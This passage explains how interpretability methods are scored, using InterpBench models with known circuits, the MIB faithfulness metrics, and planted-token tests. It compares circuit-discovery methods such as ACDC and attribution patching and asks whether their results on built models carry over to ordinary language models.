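3. Make the same kind of swap in an unassigned component, and train the transformer to keep its output unchanged.

They added the third instruction. When they left it out, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output. With it, they trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on the validation data.

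The known answer here is a list of the heads and feed-forward layers that matter, without positions. We can use it to check whether a method found the right head, but not whether that head's attention weights ranked the right representation first.

The list also depends on the intervention. Replacing a component with its average value affected the output only if the component was in the circuit, as intended, but setting some components outside the circuit to zero also affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may be because the circuits are not entirely true or because zeroing is unreliable. For components outside the circuit, the training only ensured that swapping their values between task inputs makes no difference. They can still contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

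A 2024 study used the 16 main models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons on a few hand-analysed circuits had shown no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, performed poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

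### Scoring methods on ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by whether it preserves the model's behaviour.

In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The test patches every component outside the proposed circuit with its value from an altered sentence that has a different answer. Let $m$ be the gap between the raw scores of the two answers, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. The circuit's faithfulness is

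$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

An $f$ of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same gap as the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Their circuit-model distance is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better. If circuits with none, half and all of the connections had $f$ values of 0, 0.8 and 1, the distance would be 0.35. A second score is the area under the curve, and it favours components that help the model get the answer right.

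A low distance shows that a small part of the model is enough to reproduce the behaviour under this kind of patching. It doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce that behaviour, just as one of the two incompatible explanations passing the same test doesn't rule out the other.

The benchmark also tests claims about what a representation stands for. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as carrying the one in addition, and says where the model stores the carry. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. Moving the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The algorithm's prediction for each swap is the known answer, and the experiment tests whether the model's output matches it. Directions learned from such swaps did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting representations into simpler parts, were no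 better than the representation's raw dimensions.

### Do results on built cases transfer?

Mueller and colleagues included one InterpBench model, trained on a version of the Mary and John task, so we can compare scores on a built model with scores on ordinary ones. The score on the InterpBench model is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. For GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, the score is the circuit-model distance.

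| Method | Built model (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, altered sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

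Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the built model. Reversing its ranking on the built model would have given 0.72, which suggests a systematic cause rather than noise alone. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which, like single erasures, works poorly when evidence is redundant. But both limitations should also hurt it on GPT-2, where it performed best.

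The scores also measure different things. One measures whether a method found the intended connections, and the other measures whether the connections it found preserve the behaviour, so a method could do well on only one of them. Scoring the built model both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score.

Gupta and colleagues accept that results on their models may not carry over to large ones, because theirs are very small and each performs a single task. They argue that the benchmark still serves as a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple model won't give faithful results in a large one.

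This reply works only if built models are easier than ordinary ones and otherwise similar, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models to follow the program perfectly. Basic attribution patching relies on gradients, so its poor results may come from the way they built the models. In the 2025 benchmark, the same method did well on several ordinary models, with a distance of 0.01 for the Mary and John task on Llama 3.1. A failure on a built model is a warning, but it is weaker evidence than the argument requires.

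The reply is stronger for planted tokens, because they don't change the architecture and hardly affect accuracy on ordinary text. A planted rule is also the clearest evidence a method could be asked to find, so if a method can't find "#0" in a BERT classifier that depends on it completely, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence in the same sort of classifier. But planting requires training a new model, so the test never applies to the exact model someone wants to explain. Agreement and book sentences can test that model directly, though with less certainty about what it used.

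A method's success on one test predicts its results elsewhere less well than its failure does. In the recurrent model for IMDB reviews, gradient × input had perfect precision on the single-token rule, 0.81 on the ordered pair and only 0.35 on the token in context. ALTI-Logit's lead in GPT-2 disappeared in Llama. A good score therefore supports using a method on similar models and similar evidence, but other uses need another test.

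None of these comparisons scored raw attention weights against the representations they rank, but the swapping method could be adapted to do so. One could train a review classifier so that swapping the comma's representation between two reviews also swaps the verdicts, while swapping any other representation changes nothing. The attention layer would be free to learn its own weights. If it gave the comma a low weight, as in the earlier Model B, its ranking would be wrong by a standard that didn't come from gradients or erasure. A high weight would be encouraging only for models in which one position determines the verdict, and many of Serrano and Smith's recurrent classifiers seem to have been very different.
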